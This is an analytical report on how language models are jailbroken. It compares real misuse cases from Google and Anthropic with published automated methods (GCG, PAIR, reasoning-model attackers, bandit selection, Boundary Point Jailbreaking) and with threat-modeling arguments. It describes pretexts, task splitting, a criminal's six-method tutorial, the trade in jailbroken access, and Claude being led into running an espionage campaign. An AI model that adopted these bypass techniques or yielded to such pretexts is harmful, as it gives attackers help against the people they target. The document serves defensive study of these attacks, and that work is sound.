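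The May edition also covers PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones. It sends Gemini a description of the victim's screen and taps where Gemini's reply indicates. Its built-in prompt gives Gemini a harmless role and presents the task as a geometry problem. The malware can send this prompt from every infected phone, so a readable jailbreak written once can run at scale without any search.

Google's cases show that a pretext can work on a current commercial model, but Google does not say how often pretexts succeed, so the cases cannot be compared with the laboratory success rates. Google reports that some of the requests in these cases triggered refusals, and that another Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week but could not get it to build anything that broke the rules.

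### Claude runs the attack

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to the report, the operators told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was running defensive tests, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how the operators ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on a version of Linux made for security testing and connected it to freely available break-in tools. Claude ran the commands itself and decided what to do next. In this campaign, the operators broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

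People who could build this system could probably also have run GCG from a ready-made software package. Their reliance on a cover story suggests that a lack of technical skill does not fully explain why attackers neglect suffixes. A simpler explanation is that the story worked and let them put their effort into the attack. They may also have tried other methods first that Anthropic did not see or report.

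Guru and colleagues at Anthropic studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% of the account holders used Claude to develop tools such as malware, and 80% worked through Claude Code. The share that the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though they say better detection may explain part of the increase.

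The study does not record how attackers got Claude to cooperate. If it did, it would be the best available source on jailbreak methods. It sorts 13,873 observations by MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of what hackers do to their victims' computer networks, such as stealing passwords. MITRE's separate catalog of attacks on AI systems does include jailbreaks. Google used that catalog in its May 2026 report, and the only jailbreak method it listed there was the use of expert personas and false stories.

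Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, GTG-20006, seems to be part of Russian state espionage and targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security software had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until the software no longer detected it. Anthropic describes each stage in detail, but not what the operators told Claude to get its help.

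Anthropic writes that it chose the cases because they were notable and new, and that they are not typical of misuse. All the cyber cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable model families, which have additional safeguards. The only case in the report that involved them was one of distillation, in which somebody collects a model's answers to train another model. This evidence about misuse does not settle whether anyone has jailbroken Fable in a demonstration, because a researcher can break a model's safeguards without harming anybody. Some criminal use may also have escaped detection.

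The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also reports that attackers are moving beyond basic prompting to groups of autonomous AI agents. The pretext then has to hold for many steps, while the agents see the results of their own break-ins. This gives a provider more chances to notice the attack than a single chatbot question would.

#### Checking the person instead of the story

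A false pretext can match an honest one word for word, so reading the prompt more carefully may not expose it. Anthropic has started to verify some users instead. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic's most capable models immediately block requests for plainly prohibited work, such as building ransomware. Requests that could help both attackers and defenders go through a program that verifies professional defenders.

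Verification makes falsely claiming to be a security researcher much less useful, but an attacker can still steal or buy a verified user's account.

### The trade in jailbroken access

Criminals can buy access to jailbroken models from other criminals instead of writing jailbreaks themselves. In its November 2025 report, Google described English- and Russian-language underground forums where sellers advertise AI tools much as legitimate companies do, with free versions that carry ads and paid subscriptions that add features. Almost every notable tool offered help with phishing.

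The sellers' descriptions are unreliable. A service called Xanthorox was advertised as a custom, privately hosted AI for writing malware and phishing messages. Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, connected through open-source software, and disabled the accounts behind it. Google concluded that criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on established ones, so some of these services sell a way past other companies' safeguards.

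The best-documented seller is a Russian-speaking criminal who uses the name Trim. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports findings about him by the security company Cato Networks. On March 31, 2026, Trim posted a tutorial on a Russian-language forum with six methods for getting past Claude Opus's safeguards. One method starts with ordinary professional questions that make the user look like a legitimate auditor before making the harmful request. Another treats an earlier refusal as a technical fault and repeats the request in milder words.

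Both are human-written, and the first is a multi-turn jailbreak much like Crescendo. Trim claimed that the second worked in 90% of attempts, but nobody has published a test of that figure, and Trim was about to start selling a product. Another forum user confirmed the methods in a detailed technical reply, but that user is also an anonymous criminal.

On June 21 Trim returned with the product, an automated scanner for weaknesses in websites. It combined two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5, with 14 conventional scanning tools, and Trim promised a report in under ten minutes. The prompt for Claude drew on what Trim described as a leaked system prompt from Fable 5. Cato's researchers argue that an attacker who knows the exact wording of a model's instructions can work around each clause instead of guessing.

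Cato, which sells protection against such threats, called the case the leading edge of a broader trend, but one case is weak evidence for that. The details Cato took from the forum posts are more useful. They show that a person without access to Claude's weights went from a written tutorial to a commercial product in under three months. If Claude kept refusing, Trim advised switching to another model, such as Kimi, GLM-5 or MiniMax.

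#### Cheap and disposable accounts

Trim reported paying a reseller on Telegram $4 for a Claude API key, a code that lets software use the model with the usage billed to the key's owner. At that price, the expected loss from bans in the earlier cost example falls from 20 cents to 4 cents per attempt.

Other attackers pay nothing for AI access. Anthropic describes several criminals, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who stole AI keys from their victims' software suppliers. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

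Google's May 2026 report describes attackers who register accounts automatically and cancel them before they have to pay. Others use relay software that spreads requests over many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. These methods make human trial and error easier to sustain, because a ban ends only one account. If the relay divides related requests among accounts, multi-turn attacks also become harder to detect, since no single account holds the whole sequence.

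Cheap keys and disposable accounts also reduce one advantage of searching for a suffix, which is that the provider sees no failed attempts.

### Routes that need no jailbreak

In some of the reported cases, the harm came from how attackers used the model's answers, and the requests themselves gave the model little or nothing to refuse. HONESTCUE, malware that Google found in September 2025, asks Gemini to write a short program that downloads a file and runs it, which ordinary software installers also do. Google wrote that the request is not malicious in itself and would probably not seem malicious to anyone who didn't know about the malware.

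OpenAI described a similar approach in its October 2025 misuse report. ChatGPT refused when Russian-speaking criminals asked directly for malicious code, so they asked for separate components and assembled them. Whether this counts as a jailbreak depends on the definition, because the model did nothing its developer had trained it to refuse, but the attackers got around the purpose of the training. GTG-1002 combined this approach with a false story, so one case can belong to both categories.

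Attackers can also choose a different model. In June 2025, Google found that APT28, a Russian government-backed group, was using malware against Ukraine that gets its commands from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model. The malware, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, contacts the model through the hosting site Hugging Face, probably with stolen access codes. It requests commands that list a computer's hardware and copy office documents to a folder, and its prompts use no persona or pretext. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model during a live operation.

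Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its refusals, as Qi and colleagues did with Llama 2. The modified model then answers harmful requests directly, and the attacker has no account that a provider could ban. Such a model may be weaker than the best commercial ones, which would explain why the people behind Xanthorox used Gemini.

No provider gives a percentage for any of these routes. The closest figure is from January 2025, when Google reported a "handful" of jailbreak attempts among state-backed users from more than 20 countries, who mostly wanted help with research, code and translation. This suggests that jailbreaks of any kind were a small part of state-backed misuse of Gemini. The figure doesn't cover open models that run on an attacker's own computer, because no provider sees those conversations. The reports therefore probably understate how often attackers do without a commercial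 model.

### Optimized suffixes in the record

The table lists the cases above for which someone has described how the attacker tried to get past a model's refusals. It also includes a December 2025 campaign in which criminals had chatbots write instructions for fixing a common computer problem, supplied a malicious command as the solution, and shared links to the resulting conversations.

| Attacker | Model | Method | Did it work? | Who reports it |
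|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-backed group | Gemini | Copied public jailbreak prompts | No | Google, January 2025 |
| China-linked hacker | Gemini | Claimed to be in a hacking contest | Yes | Google, November 2025 |
| TEMP.Zagros (Iran) | Gemini | Claimed to be a student or a writer | Implied | Google, November 2025 |
| GTG-1002 (China) | Claude | Claimed to be running defensive tests; split up the task | Yes | Anthropic, November 2025 |
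| APT31 (China) | Gemini | Claimed to be a security researcher | Not stated | Google, February 2026 |
| Criminals behind fake repair instructions | ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok | Presented a malicious command as a repair | Yes | Google, February 2026 |
| UNC2814 | Gemini | Assigned the model an expert role | Implied | Google, May 2026 |
| Developers of PROMPTSPY | Gemini | Built a harmless role into the malware | Implied | Google, May 2026 |
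| Trim | Claude | False professional identity, built up over several messages, and other methods | Yes, by the seller's account | Mascellino, July 2026, from Cato Networks |

As far as these descriptions show, none of the nine attackers used an optimized suffix. Google's February and May 2026 reports do not mention one.

Nine cases are few, however. If a share *s* of all real jailbreaks used suffixes, and the nine were a random sample, the chance that none of them would contain a suffix is

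$$(1-s)^9$$

If 10% of real jailbreaks used a suffix (*s* = 10%), there would still be a 39% chance that none of the nine cases did. That chance falls below 5% only if *s* is above about 28%. Google reported seven of the nine cases, and its own product was a target in all seven, so the sample is narrower than its size suggests.

The sample is not random either, and the way the companies chose their cases makes the absence of gradient-based attacks somewhat more informative. Google said it was looking for new or unusual ways of abusing AI, and Anthropic selected the most notable and novel activity. A spy agency using a working suffix would have met both criteria. The suffix would also have been easy to spot, because a block of gibberish stands out among ordinary requests more than a false story about a student project does.

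Other biases work in the opposite direction. Companies may withhold the methods that worked best, because a jailbreak becomes more dangerous as others learn to reproduce it. The Frontier Model Forum's new severity framework includes this risk, according to Kumari in *Explained*. Google could safely print samples of the cover stories because anyone could invent them. A suffix is harder to discuss in public because the string itself is the attack, although a company could still report that it had seen one.

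A more convincing test would search the full logs of banned accounts for improbable text, using the perplexity scores that Alon and Kamfonas applied to GCG prompts. The two Google reports from the first half of 2026 and Guru and colleagues' study do not describe such a search. They don't mention suffixes, but their analysts were looking at what attackers did with a model's answers.

Suffixes could also appear in attacks on models that check other models' work, one of the uses that concerned Kolter in 2023. Google's November 2025 report lists one piece of malware of this general kind, FRUITSHELL, which attackers have used in real operations. It gives them remote control of a computer and carries prompts intended to get past security software that relies on language models. In its summary, Google does not say how the prompts are worded or whether they work.

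Investigators sometimes find what criminals made with an AI model but not the conversation that produced it. In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had prepared to bypass the two-factor login of a widely used administration tool by exploiting a flaw that nobody else knew about. Google concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped find and exploit the flaw, because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It did not believe that the model was Gemini. Without the conversation, nobody outside the group can tell whether the criminals used a persona, an adversarial suffix, an open model or a series of questions that no model would have refused.

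## Language models that write jailbreaks, 2023 to 2026

Since October 2023, researchers have published several methods that use an LLM to write jailbreaks. Like GCG, these methods search automatically, but they don't need the target model's weights or gradients, and their prompts read much like the ones people post on forums.

### How PAIR works

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced PAIR, which many later studies used as a benchmark. The operator gives an attacker model a goal, such as obtaining a phishing email. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers it, and a third model, the judge, decides whether the answer is harmful. If it isn't, the attacker tries again with its earlier attempts in view:

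$$P_{i+1} \sim q_A(\,\cdot \mid \text{goal},\, P_1, R_1, S_1, \dots, P_i, R_i, S_i)$$

Each *P* is a prompt, each *R* is the target's reply, each *S* is the judge's verdict, and *q_A* is the attacker model's probability distribution over prompts. Each prompt starts a new conversation with the target, so the target never receives this history and the finished jailbreak fits in a single message.

PAIR's operator only needs to be able to send messages to the models. Most of the skill is in the instructions given to the attacker model. Chao and colleagues wrote three versions of these, based on role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority. The version based on role-play, which forum users had favored all along, found 82 of PAIR's 88 jailbreaks on Vicuna.

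Chao et al. tested PAIR on 100 harmful requests and compared it with GCG and ten popular templates from Jailbreak Chat, including versions of AIM and DAN.

| Target | PAIR | GCG, using the target's weights | Average of ten forum templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | not possible | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | not possible | 3% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | not possible | 17% |
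| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | not possible | 0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | not possible | 0% |

The comparison with the templates is loose. Chao and colleagues note that they chose the ten most successful ones, which favors the human-written prompts. But PAIR could send up to 90 prompts per request, while the last column averages the results of templates that each got one try, so a user who tried all ten would have done better than the average. The test also used the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which had just stopped responding to most copied personas.

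Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard as the judge because it rarely flagged harmless answers, but in a check against human labels it missed 47% of the harmful ones. The reported success rates are therefore probably too low, although with 90 attempts per request even rare false alarms can raise them.

PAIR took about 24 queries on average for each successful jailbreak of GPT-4. On Vicuna, it needed 34 seconds and less than three cents per jailbreak, while GCG took 1.8 hours on an expensive GPU. Chu and colleagues' timings work out to more than four minutes per question for PAIR, so its speed depends on the setup, but both studies found it much faster than GCG.

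PAIR's prompts also transferred to other models better in most cases. Of the prompts that worked on Vicuna, 27% of PAIR's also worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% of GCG's. The exception was GPT-3.5, where 57% of GCG's prompts transferred and 52% of PAIR's did. A perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%.

PAIR mostly failed on Llama 2 and the Claude models, whose developers had put more work into safety training.

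### The attacker model has to cooperate

A safety-trained model may refuse to write jailbreaks. When Chao and colleagues tested PAIR against Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 69% of requests with GPT-3.5 as the attacker and 78% with Vicuna, a much smaller model, as the attacker. They suspected GPT-3.5's safety training was partly responsible for the lower rate. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Siren*, found that PAIR failed outright with Llama 3 as the attacker, and another method failed with GPT-4o, because the models refused to write the attacks. They expected such approaches to become less practical as safety training improved.

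They trained small open models, of seven or eight billion parameters, to write jailbreaks. To create the training data, they wrote a few examples of harmful goals broken into innocent-looking questions, had a language model produce variations, and kept the questions that drew harmful replies from an advanced model such as GPT-4o. The trained models hold conversations of up to four messages and adapt each message to the previous reply. A version based on Llama 3 succeeded on 90% of requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro, and one based on Mistral succeeded on 70% of requests to GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 resisted best among the commercial models. The trained models also combined strategies that had appeared only separately in their training data.

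*Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that now covers work up to 2026, describes even smaller attackers, with one billion parameters, that could jailbreak much larger models. A 2026 abstract on the website of MCML, a machine learning center in Munich, describes Indirect Harm Optimization, which trains an attacker on a judge's ratings of the target's replies. The trained attacker also works on targets not used in its training.

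These methods still use gradients, since training any neural network does, but the gradients come from the operator's own model. The target model only has to answer messages.

### Reasoning models as attackers

By 2026, some commercial models could write jailbreaks without special training. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver tested four reasoning models as attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Reasoning models work through a problem in a hidden scratchpad before they answer. Each attacker received a goal and instructions, opened with "Hi!", and then had ten turns to get a harmful answer out of each of nine target models. Unlike in PAIR, the targets could see the whole conversation.

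The study reports an overall success rate of 97.14%. The survey repeats this figure without saying what it counts. Three language models rated every reply from 0 to 5, and a 5 meant detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. A harmful request counted as a success if any target gave any attacker a reply with the top score. That happened for 68 of the 70 requests:

$$\frac{68}{70} = 97.14\%$$

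Each request had 4 × 9 = 36 conversations of ten turns, so one top-rated reply out of 360 was enough. Pooling like this produces a high number even when most conversations fail. If every conversation had a 10% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 36 would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.10)^{36} \approx 98\%$$

The real conversations were neither independent nor equally likely to succeed, so 10% is not an estimate of the typical success rate. The calculation only shows that a user can infer little from the 97% figure about the chance of jailbreaking a particular model.

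The differences between targets are more informative. For each target, the next table gives the share of the 70 requests for which at least one of the four attackers got a top-rated reply.

| Target | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

Four attackers with ten turns each got top-rated answers from Claude 4 Sonnet on two requests out of 70. All the target models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers gave each only a one-sentence system prompt, so the results don't show how newer models or complete products with their own filters would do.

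The attackers differed just as much. DeepSeek-R1 got a top score from at least one target on 90% of the requests, while Qwen3 235B did so on 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, and sometimes lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 tended to stop after one success, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail.

#### How much skill the method removes

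Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning models make jailbreaking inexpensive and accessible to non-experts, but no non-experts took part in their study. The researchers refined the attacking models' instructions through extensive testing, and a brief order to jailbreak the target did not seem to work. The attacking models mostly used the persuasive strategies that the instructions suggested. The researchers withheld the instructions for safety reasons, so an amateur would have to write a working set or find one online. Copying a good set that someone had posted would take no more skill than copying DAN did.

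They also gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, an attacker that doesn't use a reasoning scratchpad, and only four of 900 replies got the top score. They take this as a sign that reasoning is essential, but the evidence comes from one model, and Zhao and Zhang's small attackers succeeded without a reasoning model after special training. Qwen3's failure shows that reasoning isn't sufficient either.

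The study warns more broadly of "alignment regression", in which more capable models become better at breaking other models' safeguards. Its experiment compared four models from different companies rather than successive models from one family, so it can't show such a trend.

The attackers' methods resemble the pretexts in Google's misuse reports. The attackers used flattery or friendly rapport in about 85% of their messages, an educational or research purpose in 69% and a hypothetical scenario in 66%. In a small test, the researchers reminded the target in every message to refuse if the conversation had moved toward harm, and only five of DeepSeek-R1's 900 prompts drew a top-rated answer. They did not measure how many honest users the target would refuse with the reminder in place.

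### Choosing among old jailbreaks

An attacker may not need a model to write a new jailbreak if the right existing one still works. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) studies an ordinary user who knows 70 published jailbreaks but not which one suits the target. Trying all 70 on each of the paper's 9,036 practice requests would take more than 630,000 queries.

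One method treated the choice of jailbreak as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The program starts with no preference, tries one jailbreak on each practice request, using a single query, and shifts toward the jailbreaks that succeed. Even with so few queries, it can find a jailbreak that works unusually well on one model.

On 15 open-weight models, the harmful requests succeeded 44% of the time without a jailbreak and 73% with the best single jailbreak. The bandit method reached as much as 97% on average when allowed five different jailbreaks per request. With one try per request, and with practice requests from other subject areas, its best version reached about 85%. The advantage was largest on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 6% for the jailbreak that worked best on most other models.

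The AIM persona from 2023 was still among the three strongest of the 70 jailbreaks. It had failed completely on Llama 3 in Chu and colleagues' test, so a prompt that is useless against one model can still be among the best across many. A bandit program exploits this kind of variation.

Shukla and colleagues also report that the method still succeeded about half the time when it had only the ten worst jailbreaks to choose from. The gain was small, since the requests succeeded 44% of the time without a jailbreak. Picking at random from those ten lowered the rate to about 20%, so on average these jailbreaks made the requests less likely to succeed.

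There is little evidence on commercial products. When the researchers learned the preferences on a small Llama model and applied them to Grok, 21% of the attacks succeeded, and results varied with the settings and the time of day. An average user is also unlikely to send thousands of practice requests and grade the replies automatically, and the provider of a commercial service would see all of those requests. Practicing on an open model avoids that scrutiny, and preferences learned on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model worked almost as well on the 27-billion-parameter version. An average user could also read someone else's published results instead of practicing.

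*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes UniAttack, which uses a language model to reduce each known jailbreak to its essential instruction. It then merges several into one template meant to get past the input filter, the target model's training and the output filter together. On eight models, it needed an average of 1.01 to 2.81 queries per success. The researchers say it improved on the success rates of earlier methods by 65% to 249% and cost 0.03% to 4.96% as much.

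The improvements are relative, so a gain of 249% could mean a rise from 20% to 70%. Cost is measured in tokens per successful attack. Using fewer tokens matters little to someone who wants one answer, because a PAIR jailbreak of Vicuna already cost less than three cents. Sending fewer messages could matter more to an attacker who wants to avoid a ban.

### Automated search against a deployed filter

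Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers held up well against machine-generated prompts in the company's own tests. The UK AI Security Institute has since developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method in which the attacker sees only whether the system blocks an input. The institute believes this is the first automated attack to succeed against the classifiers.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* tested the method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic protects with the classifiers. Between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts got past the latest deployed filter, and the models lost less than 5% of their normal ability. No other jailbreak in the collection combined high evasion with such a small loss on all three models.

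The sample is small, with 92% representing 23 of 25 prompts. The paper also describes a "well-resourced adversary", unlike Shukla and colleagues' average user. An attacker who learns only whether each attempt failed would presumably need many tries, and a provider could spot an account that keeps setting off the filter.

### Searching over meaning and searching over tokens

GCG and PAIR both propose a change, test it and keep what helps, but they change different things. GCG changes tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are

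$$32{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{90}$$

possible 20-token suffixes, nearly all of them gibberish. PAIR's attacker can replace the whole story in one step, for example by turning a fictional character into a safety inspector. It proposes only texts that a language model finds plausible, a tiny part of the space but one that contains most of what people have used to persuade one another.

This search can run on the target itself, so the resulting prompt doesn't have to transfer from another model. Because the prompt is readable, it also avoids the problems suffixes have with filters and repairs. The drawback is the loss of accuracy that Nikolić and colleagues measured.

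Many readers of the 2023 GCG paper expected automated optimization to take over from people. They may yet be right about automation, but with a language model varying the pretext instead of the tokens. Tests against Circuit Breakers suggest this, since a language model trained to write prompts broke that defense, which had stopped GCG almost completely.

Token search is still viable, however, and it beat PAIR in Boreiko and colleagues' comparison on open models. Boundary Point Jailbreaking is another reason not to conclude that useful optimization has to work on meaning, because a search that receives only "blocked" or "not blocked" as feedback doesn't need its text to mean anything.

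### Papers and real misuse

All these results come from researchers deliberately attacking models. Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, made this point in an article about "AI hacking AI". The examples it collected all began as tests or simulations, including Anthropic's incidents in which Claude reached real systems.

The misuse reports by Google and Anthropic don't show whether criminals use such tools. In the nine cases with a known method, none of the descriptions mentions a model that wrote the pretext. But this omission is weaker evidence than the omission of suffixes, because a false story looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. To tell the difference, an investigator would have to look at the pattern of messages, such as dozens of rewritten versions of one request within a few minutes, and relay software could hide even that.

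Criminals may also have little use for an automated jailbreak writer. They need an attacker model that won't refuse to help, and such a model may answer the harmful question itself. Using it to jailbreak a second model is worthwhile only when the second can do something the first can't, as was the case for the criminals who built Xanthorox on Gemini. It is also more useful to someone who needs a steady supply of new pretexts than to a group like GTG-1002, whose operators needed one pretext that worked on Claude.

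## What the mismatch says about threat modeling

Before releasing a chatbot, a developer can test it with prompts copied from forums, paid testers, language models that write jailbreaks, and gradient searches that use the model's weights. Since 2023, the attackers whose methods are known have used readable text, which is a reason to test readable text first when the budget is limited. But companies may have missed other attackers, and known attackers can switch methods when the easy one stops working.

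Specialists in adversarial examples usually start from the strongest attacker they can describe, whereas Apruzzese and colleagues start from the attack that needs the fewest resources to achieve the attacker's goal.

### Testing against the worst case

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explain the reasoning for the worst-case approach. An attacker with white-box access can always ignore the weights and attack as an outsider would, so the black-box threat model is a strict subset of the white-box one. A defense that withstands every white-box attack therefore withstands every black-box attack too, and its developer doesn't need to guess who will attack. The paper also points out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, so one success refutes a claim of security.

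"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" applied this argument less broadly than it could have. It judged each defense against the attacker its inventors had named, and left out one defense whose inventors claimed only black-box security. It criticized false claims of white-box security.

Knowing a defense's design helped them a great deal. Suppose a defense passes each picture through a cleaning step *g* before the classifier *f* sees it, and *g* has no usable gradient. A standard search stalls, which makes the defense look strong. An attacker who knows that *g* barely changes the picture can run it as usual, but pretend when computing the gradient that *g* does nothing:

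$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

This gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the search often needs more steps, but it still finds the errors.

Six years later, reviewers at a leading security conference accepted SABRE, a defense with a similar flaw. Its inventors had reported that one speech classifier was 83.57% accurate on ordinary inputs and 95.68% accurate under attack. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found a bug in the test code, and changing one line reduced accuracy under attack to 0% on two standard image datasets. The inventors revised the defense three times, and each time Carlini defeated the new version by changing about one line. In one version, the gradient pointed away from the errors the attacker was looking for.

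SABRE's inventors told Carlini that they meant it to resist only the attacks in their paper. He replied by citing guidelines he had co-written earlier, which say that testing a defense only against attacks not adapted to it is of very limited use.

### Where the argument breaks down for chatbots

The subset argument compares everything one attacker could do with everything another could do, but a test runs only one or a few particular attacks. Let *W* be the set of all attacks open to someone with the weights, *O* the smaller set open to an outsider, and *g* a gradient search such as GCG. If *S* is an attack's success rate, then

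$$\max_{a \in O} S(a) \le \max_{a \in W} S(a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad S(g) \le \max_{a \in W} S(a)$$

Neither inequality says whether GCG does better or worse than the best outsider.

In Scale AI's tests of the defense RR, GCG had an attack success rate of 2.9% with the weights, and people reached 51.7% without them. Anyone with the weights can also hold a conversation with the model, so the worst case was at least 51.7%, about 18 times GCG's figure. The subset argument was correct, but a developer who took GCG's result for the worst case would have badly underestimated the risk.

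The search misses jailbreaks that people find because it tries only a small fraction of the possible prompts. Suppose a successful conversation has five user messages of 80 tokens each. A search limited to a 20-token suffix cannot produce those 400 tokens. If the limit is 400 tokens and the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are 12.8 million possible single-token swaps at each step. GCG tests 512 of them, or one in 25,000.

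Now suppose that a weak pretext becomes a strong one when eight particular tokens change together, and that every version in between is a garbled mixture that works worse than either. The right combination is one of

$$32{,}000^{8} \approx 10^{36}$$

possibilities for those eight positions, and the 2023 search tested 256,000 candidates in total. A person chooses the new story first and then writes all the words to fit it.

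GCG's objective, a compliant opening to the next reply, also does not suit conversations. The model would answer Crescendo's harmless first question anyway, so the objective cannot be used to distinguish a useful first question from a useless one.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed signs that a gradient search is not working properly. Earlier results from language models show at least three of them.

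| Warning sign | Result on language models |
|---|---|
| Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks | On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests without the weights, and GCG on 56% with them |
| Random search finds what the gradient search misses | Under one fluency limit, a random search averaged 82% on ten open models, and an adapted GCG 24% |
| A looser limit does not raise the success rate | In Jain and colleagues' fluency test, 20-token suffixes succeeded 32% of the time and 10-token suffixes 52% |

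With images, these signs usually meant that the defense was hiding its gradient, but with text the search itself is more likely the cause, because it swaps whole tokens and has no smooth path to follow. Part of the random search's lead also comes from its handwritten template.

A defense that survives GCG has therefore earned only a little trust. Suppose that half of new defenses are strong and that strong ones always survive. All four defenses in the Scale AI study were weak against people, but three of them had kept GCG below 3%. If three in four weak defenses survive GCG, then

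$$P(\text{strong} \mid \text{survived}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.75} \approx 57\%$$

If three in four weak defenses survive GCG, passing the test raises the developer's confidence that a defense is strong from 50% to 57%. Three in four is probably too high, because Li and colleagues chose defenses that had done well against automated attacks. If only one in four survived, the developer's confidence would rise to 80%. The developer learns much more from a failed test, since a defense that falls to GCG is certainly weak.

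### Testing against the cheapest route

Counting costs, as Apruzzese and colleagues recommend, has a simple consequence. An attacker who can reach the same result by several routes pays

$$c = \min(c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n)$$

so making one route more expensive does nothing once another is cheaper. A perfect defense against suffixes would have achieved little in early 2023, when personas were free. On the other hand, a filter that stops only amateurs is worth having if most attackers are amateurs.

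FAR.AI estimated the cost of some of these routes in July 2026. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI staff collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and built software to combine them. They ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area such as chemical weapons or hacking.

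| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | From expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

Expert guidance was about 12 times as productive per attack as random search on Grok and about 26 times as productive on Gemini. The techniques were public, so the advantage came from knowing which ones to combine.

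FAR.AI subtitled its own account, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". That follows from the formula for an attacker who would accept any of the four models and so pays $58. It doesn't hold for an attacker who needs something only the best-protected models can do.

The high cost of creating a jailbreak offers less protection when others can copy it. If one person spends $14,200 on a jailbreak and posts it, and 1,000 people use it before the developer notices, the cost is $14.20 per user, and amateurs have an expert's attack. A developer who plans for weak attackers must also quickly notice and block jailbreaks that strong attackers publish.

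The $14,200 is also only a lower bound, because FAR.AI's search had still found nothing at that cost. The developers of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could study the same public techniques beforehand, and FAR.AI says that passing its test does not make a model secure. An attacker who designed a new attack for one of these models might spend more or less.

Worst-case testing has the opposite weakness, because it can give a developer no basis for choosing between options. Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 of the defenses they tested, most of them more than 90% of the time, so all 12 fail by a strict worst-case standard. FAR.AI's test distinguishes between models that might get the same result in worst-case testing, which could help a buyer choose a chatbot for a chemistry department.

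### Where gradient attacks still matter

An attacker who runs an open model privately can retrain it and doesn't need suffixes. Suffixes can still be useful when a company builds, say, an email assistant on the same model. An outsider cannot retrain the company's copy but can download the model, compute a string on it, and plant the string in a message the assistant will read. If the company has not altered the model, the string doesn't have to transfer to a different one. This is a form of prompt injection, one of Kolter's main concerns.

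Carlini and colleagues found in 2023 that gradient search works much better on images than on text. The same should apply to sound recordings, which also consist of numbers that an attacker can change slightly. Simple attacks work on images too, such as the written instructions that Microsoft's red team put on them, so a developer whose product accepts images has to test both kinds of attack.

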